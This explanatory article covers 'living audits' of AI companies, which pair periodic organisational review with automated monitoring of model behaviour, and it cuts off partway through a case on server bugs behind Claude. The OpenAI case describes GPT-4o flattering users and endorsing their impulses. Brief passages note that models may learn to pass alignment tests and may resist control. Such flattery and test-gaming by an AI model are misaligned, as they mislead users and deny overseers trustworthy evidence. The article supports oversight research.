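# Living audits of AI systems: slow review of the organisation combined with automated monitoring of model behaviour

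## What a living audit is and why single audits go out of date

A living audit is an audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) company that continues after its first report. Outside assessors return at intervals to study how the company makes safety decisions, and automated tests track how its models behave between reviews. A finding lapses when the conditions it was based on change. The idea comes from *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which called for "living assessments, not stale PDFs". Nobody has yet carried out a complete living audit.

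### Audits, evaluations and inspections

In a third-party audit, an independent body checks whether a company's claims are true and its practices meet a standard. The auditors work partly from material the public cannot get, such as internal test results, decision logs and interviews with staff. They then publish a conclusion for customers, insurers, investors and governments, who could not check this themselves.

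A model evaluation is narrower than an audit. It measures what a model does or can do, such as how often it gives usable help with a cyberattack, and the developer can run one itself. An auditor would take that score as evidence but would also ask whether the developer tested the same model it released, and whether a bad score would have stopped the release.

Many large companies also have an internal audit department. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) say that it checks governance, risk management and internal controls and reports directly to the board. It should have free access to internal information, which few outsiders get. Brundage and colleagues nonetheless consider it too close to the company to give outsiders credible assurance on its own. A company can hire an outside firm to do its internal auditing, but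 that firm then works for the board.

Regulators have legal authority to inspect companies. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, regularly inspects drug manufacturers and publishes the results. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) present this practice as a model for AI in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*. Most assessors who get inside an AI company today, however, work under a contract negotiated with that company, and the company can influence the timing, the scope and what they publish.

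### What changes after the auditors leave

The product that customers call "the model" has several parts, and the company can change most of them without changing the product's name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists the technical parts: the weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine a model's output), the system prompt (standing instructions that the company places before the user's message), filters that block dangerous requests or answers, sources the model can search, tools it can use, and routing rules that choose which model handles a request. The people who use the system and those who run it also change.

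| What changes | How it happens | Rough pace |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training, compression, or replacement by a new model | Weeks to months |
| System prompt | The company edits a text | Hours to days |
| Safety filters | The company adds or retunes a filter | Days to weeks, faster after an incident |
| Request routing | Requests go to a different model or a different server setup | Days to months |
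| Connected tools | The model gains search, file access or control of other software | Weeks to months |
| Users | New groups arrive and find new uses | All the time |
| Staff | People leave, teams merge, managers change | Months |
| Release rules | Executives or the board rewrite them | Often a year or more |

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) reports that Anthropic put its Fable 5 model back into service on 1 July 2026 with a new safety filter and the same weights. Google noted in its changelog on 8 October that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash now went to Gemini 3.8 Flash, although the old name still worked. OpenAI says in its documentation that it changes its server configuration a few times a year, which can alter the output of an unchanged model. Abraham and Bucknall found that the Chinese company DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen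 months.

An audit can go out of date even if the developer doesn't change the model. In early 2023 outside programmers released AutoGPT, a program that chained together several copies of a language model to pursue multi-step plans. People had assumed that models which only produced text could not do this, and according to Manheim and colleagues no internal audit had tested for it. An accurate audit from the previous autumn would therefore have become incomplete.

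An organisation changes more slowly than its models. Gomez and colleagues rate the decay of assurance as fast for findings about models, medium for the systems around the models, such as access controls and logging, and slow for governance. These ratings are judgements, not measurements. The average pace can also mislead, because an organisation may keep a release rule for two years and then drop it in one meeting.

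Outsiders often cannot tell when an audit finding is out of date. Facchini read the documentation and contracts of five model providers and one hosting company. Their stated notice periods for withdrawing a generally available model ranged from none to six months. Facchini could compare the promised notice with the actual notice in two cases, and OpenAI and Mistral had each promised six months but gave three. None of the contracts guaranteed that a model would stay the same.

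Even while a model is still on sale, it may be hard to match it to its safety report. Abraham and Bucknall looked at nine providers, seven of which published safety figures, and found none that let an outsider confirm that the system answering a request was the one in the report. For example, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 lists results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but not which dated version produced them, while customers could call a version labelled with the date 7 August 2025. One person did the scoring, using public documents and ordinary customer access, so the finding covers only what outsiders can verify, not what the companies know internally. The obstacle does not seem to be purely technical, since the hosting company Replicate already labels each deployed version with a code computed from its contents, which an evaluator can record and compare later.

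### The two halves

A living audit has two parts because a company's organisation and its models' behaviour change at very different speeds. The slower part is organisational assessment, in which assessors use interviews, documents and observation to judge how the company makes and carries out safety decisions. Behavioural monitoring is faster and uses automated, repeated tests or measurements of what a model does.

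Suppose managers cut a safety team's testing time from three weeks to three days to keep a launch date, and the team signs off. Brundage and colleagues describe this kind of pressure as a built-in conflict of interest at companies that both build models and decide whether they are safe to release. The model may still pass every test this time. Its answers won't show that the review was shortened, and only someone who talks to the team or reads the messages about the launch date will find out that the safeguard has stopped working.

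Conversely, a model's behaviour can change in ways that no interview would bring up. Facchini asked language models whether to invest in a start-up, and how much, keeping the pitch the same and varying only the founder's name, gender, origin and university. One of the models was a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which customers choose because its behaviour should not change. Facchini sent it the same 5,400 requests in September 2025 and September 2026. In the first round, founders with French names got larger sums than founders with White American names, by 0.30 standard deviations. A year later, that advantage had disappeared, and the advantage of having attended an elite university had shrunk from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations.

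An assessor at OpenAI might have learned that engineers had altered the servers, but would be unlikely to have discovered that French founders had lost their premium, because the company was not running the test that showed it. An investment fund using the model would have had even less information, since it had changed nothing itself.

The evidence is stronger for the overall pattern than for any single figure. A joint test of nine effects found a difference between the two years (p = 0.005), but no individual effect passed the strictest statistical test. The cause of the difference is unknown, and there is no record of which model produced the 2025 responses. Ordinary run-to-run variation is a less likely explanation, because a repeat five weeks after the second round showed no detectable difference from that round.

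Some findings remained valid. The preference for elite graduates appeared in all sixteen test runs, across five providers, so the broad statement "these models favour elite graduates" still held after several of the models behind it were gone. The size of the effect and the link to a particular product did go out of date. Three of the four models from 2025 could not be retested under the same name by the same route. New York City has required yearly independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but it lets an employer rely on a result for up to a year, which is long enough for all of these changes to occur.

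### Safety culture and post-market monitoring

Each half of a living audit draws on an older idea. The organisational review draws on safety culture, meaning the shared habits and incentives that decide whether people in an organisation raise safety problems and whether anyone acts on them. The term entered wide use after the Chernobyl disaster, when the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group used it in its 1986 report on the accident. Two plants with identical procedures can treat an operator who wants to stop work differently, and the term gave investigators a way to discuss such differences. Manheim and colleagues note that US aviation assessments ask employees how they perceive their company's safety culture, and that managers of crewed spaceflight gave lower-level staff more power to veto a decision when they noticed a problem. Organisational assessment borrows these methods.

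Post-market monitoring is the systematic collection of evidence about a product's safety after its maker has made it available for sale or use. The term comes from product-safety law. Rules for medicines and medical devices used the similar terms "post-marketing surveillance" and "post-market surveillance" before the European Union's AI Act of 2024 required post-market monitoring of high-risk AI systems. It is broader than behavioural monitoring because it includes complaints, accident reports and patterns of use as well as tests. The maker usually does the monitoring. An outside auditor can use the results, but someone still has to check that the maker collected them honestly.

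### Continuous auditing before AI

Accountants faced a version of this problem when companies moved their records from paper into large computer systems. *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 2018, a reprint of their 1991 article) describes one response, the Continuous Process Auditing System, built at AT&T Bell Laboratories for the telephone company's internal auditors. It copied figures from the company's routine reports to an auditor's workstation and compared them with what the auditor expected.

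*CPAS/CCM experiences* (Vasarhelyi, 1996) gives billing as an example. The dollars billed were supposed to equal the invoices received, minus the value of those that failed error checks, plus or minus any change in the invoices held back. If the figures differed by more than a set amount, the system raised an alarm. There were four grades of alarm: faults in the auditing system itself, matters that operating managers could handle, problems that needed an "exception audit" by a human auditor, and crises that top management had to hear about. Tests that auditors would normally perform once a year could run every day.

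Bell Labs tried the system on two very large financial systems but never put it into regular service. Critics inside the company objected that it was monitoring, not auditing. They had a point, because the software could check only what passed through it and so could not flag a transaction that an executive had kept out of the accounts. Vasarhelyi also conceded that most organisations probably lacked the data and experience to know where to set the alarm thresholds. Anyone monitoring an AI model must likewise decide how much change is too much. The method still spread. *Putting Continuous Auditing Theory into Practice* (2018) cites a 2006 survey by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers in which half of the responding firms used some form of continuous auditing.

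Proposals to audit algorithms continuously also predate the models of current frontier companies. *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI* (Mökander and Floridi, 2021) calls such auditing "a process, not a destination" and recommends that auditors keep monitoring a system's output. It lists how to trigger an audit among the unsolved problems. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley and colleagues, 2021) says that an audit's subject can be a person, an organisational unit or a technical system, and that these kinds of audit complement one another. This is close to the two halves of a living audit, although the paper's definition also allows a company to audit itself.

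Minkkinen and colleagues applied the accounting idea to AI more directly in 2022. *Auditing of AI* (2024) summarises their definition: an electronic support system that checks an AI system against norms and standards automatically and in nearly real time. Facchini raises the good objection that such schemes give the monitoring to the organisation that uses the AI, but a business that rents a model from a provider neither controls changes to it nor hears about all of them. A living audit of the provider would put the assessors closer to where the changes are made, if the provider gave them access.

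### Where the evidence comes from

There is no complete living audit to examine, so the evidence has to come from cases that contain part of one. Faults in deployed chatbots and repeated tests of models on sale show what behavioural monitoring can do. Reviews at Boeing and at nuclear plants, and METR's assessments inside Anthropic and OpenAI, do the same for organisational assessment. Government cloud security and medical device regulation have used both for years, long enough for failures to come to light. The AI rules and pledges of 2025 and 2026 show how much of the idea companies have accepted or must obey. The questions for each case are what problems the checks found, which kind of check found them, and what the checks missed.

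## The January 2026 proposal for audit findings that expire

The call for living assessments came out in the same month as the launch of an organisation to promote them. On 15 January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, announced the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that wants outsiders to audit the most advanced AI models. Fortune covered the launch in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes it as an unusually action-oriented think tank. It plans a few pilot audits, to go "from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100", and does not intend to become the industry's auditor.

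Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the company as a whole, because an accurate finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. Auditors might show that a public chatbot is well controlled while the company's own researchers use a stronger model with fewer safeguards. Or a company might guard its public service well but leave its stored weights poorly protected, so that a thief could copy them and run the model without filters. Brundage and colleagues call such mistakes abstraction errors. Treating a test of last month's configuration as a test of today's is another abstraction error, and it is one reason they give for continuous monitoring.

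### Three speeds of checking

The core of the proposal, in section 5.5 of the paper, is that auditors should check each thing about as often as it changes.

Governance, safety culture, release rules, incident response and security change slowly, so auditors would study them in depth once or twice a year. One aim of this organisational assessment is to find where practice departs from written policy.

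An event-triggered review is an extra examination outside the regular schedule, prompted by events such as a major training run, a release, further training of an existing model, or an incident. The auditors check whether the company applied its planned safeguards and whether its decision to accept the remaining risk was reasonable. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major models came out roughly every 110 days. At that rate, an auditor who visited once a year would learn of about three releases only after they had happened.

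The fastest changes are in the model's responses through its API (the interface that other software uses to reach it), its configuration and how people use it. For these, the proposal relies on software that runs continuously, logs changes and raises an alert when the system departs from what the auditors certified.

Besides the pace of change, Brundage and colleagues say auditors should weigh how much harm a change could do, how uncertain the original finding was, and how much confidence the audit is supposed to give. For example, the protection of stored weights may change slowly, but a yearly check would be too infrequent because a single lapse could be irreversible.

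In the comparison by Gomez and colleagues, tests of models are the most expensive kind of audit work and the most likely to delay a release, while governance reviews are cheap and cause little delay. The evidence that expires soonest under the schedule is therefore also the most expensive to renew, which is a strong practical reason to automate as much of the testing as possible.

A lead auditor has to combine all this evidence and take responsibility for the conclusion, including the work of any specialists hired for subjects such as biosecurity. Suppose monitoring shows a small rise in harmful answers, a security specialist reports that engineers loosened a filter, and a member of the safety team mentions in an interview that nobody consulted them about the change. Each fact might be harmless alone, but together they suggest that the company changes its safeguards without review. The paper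 clearly assigns this task to the lead auditor but has no worked-out method for it, and calls for research on a standard way to combine such different kinds of evidence.

### Certificates that state their conditions

Live certification is a way to update audit findings as the schedule produces new evidence. Each certificate lists the conditions under which it is valid, such as the model version, the safety configuration and the route by which customers reach the model. It also defines a material change, one large enough that nobody should rely on the finding without a new check. When a material change occurs, the auditor flags or downgrades the certificate until a review is complete. The company is supposed to announce changes in advance. Brundage and colleagues also suggest a public tracker, run by an oversight body, where anyone could look up a company's latest audit conclusions.

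Other industries do something similar. A company certified under the main international standard for information security must keep its controls working and correct weaknesses as conditions change. In European aviation, an organisation must apply to amend its approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements. But AI companies change their products far more often than airlines change their maintenance departments, and the effects of changes to AI products can be subtle or build up gradually.

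The proposal allows for expiry dates as well as conditions. *R-BED*, a framework published in November 2026 for evaluating AI systems, combines the two. It states that evidence has "a validity period, not a refresh rate", so someone reviews the evidence when the period ends or when a declared dependency changes, whichever comes first. Continuous assurance then doesn't mean running every test continuously. Combining expiry dates with conditions is sensible because conditions catch the changes that people thought to list, and the expiry date eventually catches the others.

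### Four levels of assurance

How much of this an auditor can do depends on access, time and money. The proposal therefore defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how far a sceptical outsider could rely on an audit's conclusion. They do not grade the company's safety, so an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are poor.

| Level | Duration | Access | Continuous monitoring | Rough cost | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
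|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Requests to several model versions, some internal documents, a few interviews | None | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | Partial view of the system's workings, decision records, interviews across teams | Limited: a check that the audited system is the one in use | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
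| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to models, any system or decision, internal safety messages | Extensive and automated | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Permanent | All of the above, plus hardware checks and surprise inspections | All systems that matter for risk | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to the costs, and their dates for the two upper levels assume that significant investment starts soon.

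At AAL-1, auditors examine a single system. They can switch its safety filters on and off and read the reasoning it writes before answering. This is enough to find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, basic failures of the safeguards, and obvious gaps between the company's policies and its documents. Auditors would miss abilities that take skill to draw out. They also could not tell whether staff do what the documents describe, because at this level they rely mostly on what the company tells them. The paper warns that conclusions reached this way soon go out of date.

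An AAL-2 audit relies more on direct evidence. The auditors repeat some of the company's tests, read records of release decisions, and interview people in the safety, security, policy and product teams. They can catch carelessness or a company that reported only its favourable results. But they assume that the parts they sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them, so a company that kept a second, undisclosed system could pass.

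AAL-3 is meant to deal with deception too. Auditors see major training runs, releases and safety exceptions as they happen, and they may examine anything in the company. They should be able to detect most concealment, large undisclosed training runs and changes that undermine earlier findings. The remaining weak point is the monitoring, since the auditors have to assume nobody has tampered with it.

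AAL-4 drops even that assumption. Several independently chosen teams would inspect data centres at short notice, take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers who report hidden computing power. In the paper, this level is meant for uses such as checking compliance with an AI agreement between the United States and China. These auditors could still miss an entirely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in the cryptography behind their logs.

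Access to documents may be less useful than the table suggests. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Jacek Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. If he is right, the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters a good deal, because auditors don't talk to staff across the company until AAL-2.

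The gap between AAL-2 and AAL-3 is larger. Automatic downgrading and an assessment of safety culture both first appear in the paper's plan for AAL-3, so that is the first level to include both halves of a living audit. For the near term, however, the paper recommends AAL-1 for all frontier developers, which it defines as those within about a year of the state of the art, and AAL-2 for the most advanced of them. A company could follow that advice fully without undergoing a living audit. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues called AAL-3 very difficult, and they did not know of any explicit third-party assessment of safety culture at a frontier AI company.

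Part of the difficulty is that small actions can have large effects. Someone can disable a safety feature in moments or carry a model's weights out of the building on a memory stick. The paper's technical suggestions include one-way data links, which would send a small, agreed stream of information out of a data centre without letting commands in. A simpler suggestion is to place auditors inside the company with roughly an employee's access.

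### An invented certificate over 180 days

Suppose an auditor working at AAL-3 certifies a company that sells one chatbot. The auditor finds that the chatbot rarely gives usable help with cyberattacks and that the company tests every new model for this before releasing it. The certificate has five conditions.

1. Customers get the model version that the auditors examined.
2. The safety instructions in the system prompt and the settings of the safety filters stay as the auditors recorded them.
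3. In a weekly test of 2,000 requests for help with cyberattacks, the chatbot gives usable help at most 20 times. (It did so 8 times during the audit.)
4. The safety team finishes its tests before anyone approves a release.
5. The company has a head of safety who can block a release and who reports to the board.

| Day | What happens | What the auditors find | Status afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
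| 0 | The auditors issue the certificate | All five conditions hold | Valid |
| 12 | The company edits the system prompt to make answers shorter | The safety instructions are the same; an extra test gives 9 usable answers | Valid |
| 49 | The weekly test gives 31 usable answers and sets off an alert | Under heavy traffic, a filter times out and lets requests through | Flagged |
| 63 | The company has repaired the filter | Two weekly tests in a row give 7 and 10 usable answers | Valid |
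| 90 | The company releases a fine-tune, a version with extra training in programming | Condition 1 no longer holds, so an event-triggered review begins | Downgraded |
| 111 | The auditors finish the review | The new version passes, and the safety team had tested it before release | Valid, for the new version |
| 130 | The head of safety leaves | A deputy takes over but has no power to block a release | Flagged |
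| 180 | The auditors carry out the half-yearly review | The deputy approved the next model before the tests were finished | First finding valid, second withdrawn |

On day 49 the filter was still switched on and its settings matched the record, so an auditor reading the configuration would have seen nothing wrong. Only a test that sent requests through the whole system revealed the problem. After day 130 the weekly results stayed good. The model that the deputy had approved too early had not yet reached customers, so finding the mistake took interviews and release records because no test of the public chatbot could have revealed it.

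The auditors also depended on the company's honesty. A newspaper might have reported that the head of safety had left, but probably not that the deputy lacked a veto. If the company had said nothing, the certificate would have looked valid for another fifty days.

The downgrade on day 90 shows why the proposal calls for advance notice. For three weeks, customers used a version that no valid finding covered. With three weeks' warning, the auditors could have finished before the release. Even with only one product and one new version, the company had a fully valid certificate on only 95 of the 180 days.

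### How large a change is material

The limit of 20 in the third condition is arbitrary, and a different limit would have changed the results. If the chatbot's true rate stays at 8 usable answers in 2,000 and weekly results vary only by chance, a limit of 10 would produce a false alarm in about 18% of weeks, or nearly five times in the half-year. A limit of 20 would produce almost none. A limit of 40 would also produce almost none, but it would have missed the faulty filter on day 49. Even if the true rate quadrupled to 32 in 2,000, the result would exceed 40 in fewer than one week in ten.

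Customers will stop checking a certificate that is flagged every month without good reason, but if it changes only after a dramatic failure, the warning reaches them too late. Better statistics can separate real changes from chance, but deciding how much additional help with cyberattacks is too much requires a judgement about harm. Financial auditors can express a material error as a sum of money, whereas changes in a model's honesty, refusals and hacking skill have no common unit.

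People who certify other software have the same problem. *SoK* (2026) examines Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. An evaluation takes months, so when a company updates its product weekly or daily, the certificate describes a version that is long out of date by the time it appears. The paper considers two solutions. Evaluators could certify the process that produces the updates and check a sample of them, or certify a small, stable core and let the rest change. It finds that neither is workable yet, and that each gives up part of what a certificate now means. A living audit would use some of both, since organisational assessment looks at the process and the conditions define a core, but it would also inherit the unsolved problems of both.

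*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) states that a finding about robustness is valid only while its conditions apply, but reports that one practitioner cautioned against reassessing a system after every minor change.

Brundage and colleagues admit that there is no agreement on what should trigger a new certification. They propose that each certificate should define which changes count as material, that auditors should avoid overreacting, and that the industry should invest in monitoring and work towards shared definitions. They say auditors will need definitions like the one in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which has criteria for when one model is "similarly safe" to another. The paper describes this work fairly but does not do it. Of the three kinds of check, event-triggered reviews are least affected, because a release or a resignation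 either happened or did not. Thresholds matter most for continuous monitoring, where changes are also most frequent.

### Who pays the auditor

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one that finds too much fault. Brundage and colleagues note that this arrangement led to rubber-stamping in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. They say that payment should never depend on the result, but accept that this is not enough, since an auditor may still hope for the next contract. A living audit could increase the temptation to be lenient, because an auditor with a contract over several years risks the relationship with every downgrade, while one who delivers a single report risks only one future job.

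The usual safeguards for auditor independence fit the AI industry badly. Ethics rules in accounting often treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. To stay under 15%, a firm that only audited frontier AI developers would need at least seven clients of equal size, and there are few such developers. The paper acknowledges that AI auditing may need a higher limit. It also estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluations of frontier AI, and says many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that develop it. As a compromise, it proposes barring lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit and requiring everyone else to disclose theirs.

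The proposal is stricter at AAL-3, where someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. Insurers could pay, because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. The money could also come from a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, or fees from businesses that use the models. Brundage and colleagues do not choose among these, since there is little evidence on which works best; one of the few studies they cite is an experiment with pollution auditors in India. They wanted to see progress towards an alternative to company payment by the end of 2026. AAL-3 was not yet feasible, however, and the company may still pay at the levels that auditors could use first.

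In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists found in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* that safety claims about AI still rested entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors they had selected. It called for an independent clearinghouse to handle accreditation and funding. The same month the Center for Democracy and Technology warned in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. A certificate that stays valid because nobody wants to downgrade it would have this effect.

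Changing who pays auditors would not remove every pressure on them. Auditors who work alongside a company's staff for years may come to like them, and Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that embedding auditors was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) accepts that long proximity could weaken independence, and suggests that colleagues who work elsewhere periodically review the embedded team's findings. It also acknowledges that evaluators must commit staff permanently, and that the company must host them and manage the security risks. It still concludes that continuous assessment is probably already worthwhile, because AI is advancing so quickly.

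### The industry's narrower version

In August 2025, five months before the AVERI proposal, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, published a report on how its members use third parties for assessment. The report explicitly excludes broader AI auditing and regulatory compliance, and it describes three jobs that outsiders can do.

Assessors' first job is to confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests, examining whether a test measures what it is supposed to, or reviewing the reasoning that leads from the results to a decision to release. For instance, they might ask whether a quiz on pathogens measures the ability to make a biological weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. Assessors can also test robustness by using their own methods or trying to break through the safeguards as an attacker would. Finally, they can provide the company with expertise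 or extra staff, in which case they are helping with the internal assessment more than checking it.

These are useful tasks, and an auditor in a living audit would do many of them. In the Forum's report, however, the developer controls the process. It decides when to bring in outsiders and how deeply they look, and it gives them only the minimum information they need. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods, widen the inquiry if they find something unexpected, and hold it against a company if it refuses access without a good reason.

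The Forum argues for caution because few outside organisations can do the work well, there are no common technical standards, and every additional person with access to a model's weights or safeguards adds to the risk of a leak. The report suggests that confirming a few selected results may be enough for a model that is far from any dangerous threshold. These are good reasons to limit what assessors may copy or publish, but weaker reasons to let the company decide when an assessment takes place, since a company under pressure to release has the most to gain from choosing a convenient date.

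The Forum's report also acknowledges that its reviews of safety arguments apply to one point in time and may miss later changes or deterioration, and that documents describe how a safeguard should work, which may not be how it works in operation. A living audit is designed to fill both gaps. The report does not propose any way for a finding to lapse.

### Evidence before verification

A more fundamental objection came from Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, but was writing in a personal capacity. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because an auditor can only verify a claim that is precise enough to be wrong. In Cotra's view, what AI companies say about the risk of losing control of their systems is too general for anyone to confirm or disprove. There is no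 settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment test may only mean that the model has learned to do well on such tests.

Cotra sees value in outsiders auditing safety policies, but thinks the priority should be to produce and publish much more evidence. Outside investigators would form hypotheses about the risk and look for creative ways to test them, as scientists do, instead of checking off the claims in a company's safety case.

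According to this argument, publication has three benefits. First, companies can learn about each other's methods in enough detail to try them, whereas sharing such details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. Second, scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, can join the discussion about standards. Third, readers can judge whether an auditor's investigation was thorough or lenient, which they can't do if the auditor publishes only a verdict.

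Brundage and colleagues had already accepted part of the premise in January, when they wrote that third parties did little verification partly because companies had not made specific enough claims. But their plan would make much less public than Cotra's. The board, senior executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report, while the public would get a standard summary of the scope, the level of assurance and the conclusions. A customer could see from the summary that a certificate had been downgraded, but could not check whether the auditor had been right to leave it unchanged the month before.

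Secrecy is also useful, because a company can train a model to pass published test questions, and some questions about biological weapons would be dangerous to publish. Cotra accepts that full openness is impossible. METR's August 2026 report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had an appendix on its methods but left out the prompts and code.

The objection affects some certificates more than others. The five conditions of the invented certificate are all precise enough to check, and auditors can establish whether tests were finished before a release without a mature science of AI risk. If a certificate stated that a model would not resist human control, auditors could attach conditions to it and monitor them every day, but they could not yet say which conditions would make the statement true.

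## Two faults in deployed chatbots in 2025 that testing missed

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each missed a fault in testing, released it in a chatbot with millions of users, and then explained publicly what had gone wrong. Their accounts contain enough dates and internal detail to judge what a living audit's organisational review and automated monitoring could each have found, and how early.

### OpenAI's flattering update

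OpenAI often retrained GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, making five major updates in the year after its launch in May 2024, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update of 25 April 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic, pleasing users at the expense of honest answers. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

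| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gets emails from people who say ChatGPT understands them as nobody ever has, and asks colleagues to look into it |
| 27 March | OpenAI releases the previous update, known internally as GG |
| 24 to 25 April | OpenAI rolls out the new update, known internally as HH |
| 27 April | After two days of complaints, OpenAI decides to withdraw HH and edits the system prompt late that night to limit the damage |
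| 28 April | OpenAI starts to put GG back, which takes about 24 hours |
| 29 April and 2 May | OpenAI publishes two post-mortems |

The first post-mortem, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, and the second explained how this had happened. In the later stages of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI added a reward signal to HH's training based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this signal, together with changes to memory and newer data, weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and the post-mortem reports no experiment that separates the causes.

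OpenAI had checked the update in four ways before release. The results of its offline evaluations, which used fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. The safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, a small group of users got the new version, HH, while others kept the old one. The HH users seemed to like it. They were also more likely to come back every day, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries. None of these checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

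The fourth check was a "vibe check", in which experts on the model's behaviour talked to it at length. Some of them said it felt slightly off. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The newspaper's sources remember a clearer warning. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team had found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts are hard to reconcile from outside, but an assessor with access to the channel would probably have settled the matter quickly.

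Managers then had to weigh good numbers against a few people's impressions. They launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it, a decision OpenAI later described as "the wrong call". OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

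### What an audit could have found at OpenAI

The missing test was the easiest part to find. On any visit before April, an auditor could have compared OpenAI's rules for its models with its list of release tests and seen that one rule had no test. Organisational assessment could therefore have found this gap in the behavioural tests without anyone querying the model.

Outside monitoring of the model's answers would have been more useful in March, before HH, than in April. A daily test for flattery might have raised an alarm about HH on 25 April, but users complained that same day and OpenAI was undoing the update by the 27th. GG, the version that OpenAI restored, was sycophantic too, and Altman admitted that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. GG had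 been the default for four weeks without causing a comparable outcry, so repeated testing during that time would have added information that complaints did not.

Even a good test might not have changed the decision to release the model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company should certainly have had tests for sycophancy, but he asked what they would have shown. A modest rise in a flattery score would have been one bad result among many good ones, and OpenAI had no agreed limit above which it would hold back a release.

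The release decision was an organisational failure, and a half-yearly visit would probably have come too late. Assessors would have needed an event-triggered review or a permanent place in the company. But OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it prominently, and its *Model Release Notes* mentioned only "subtle changes to the way it responds". An auditor could easily have missed it if the company decided which updates were big enough to report. Reviewing every major update instead would have meant a review about every ten weeks for this model alone.

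The testers' warning also looks clearer in hindsight than it was at the time. OpenAI has not said how often its testers felt uneasy about an update that then turned out fine, and if that happened often, ignoring them once was not obviously reckless. An outside assessor would have had no better grounds for stopping the release than the managers did, but could have asked what the testers meant by "off" and whether anyone had followed it up. Running a few dozen conversations designed to elicit flattery would have taken perhaps a day and given the managers evidence beyond the testers' impression.

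### Three bugs in the servers behind Claude

In August 2025, three faults in the software that runs Claude made some answers worse. Anthropic had not decided to change Claude's behaviour, and the model weights and company policies stayed the same. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published on 17 September, describes each fault.

| Fault | Models affected | Dates in 2025 | Share of requests |
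|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September, longer on outside cloud platforms | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Out-of-place characters appeared in answers | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 25 to 28 August; Sonnet 4 until 2 September | Not published |
| The software sometimes dropped the likeliest next word | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 25 or 26 August to 4 September; Opus 3 until 12 September | Not published |

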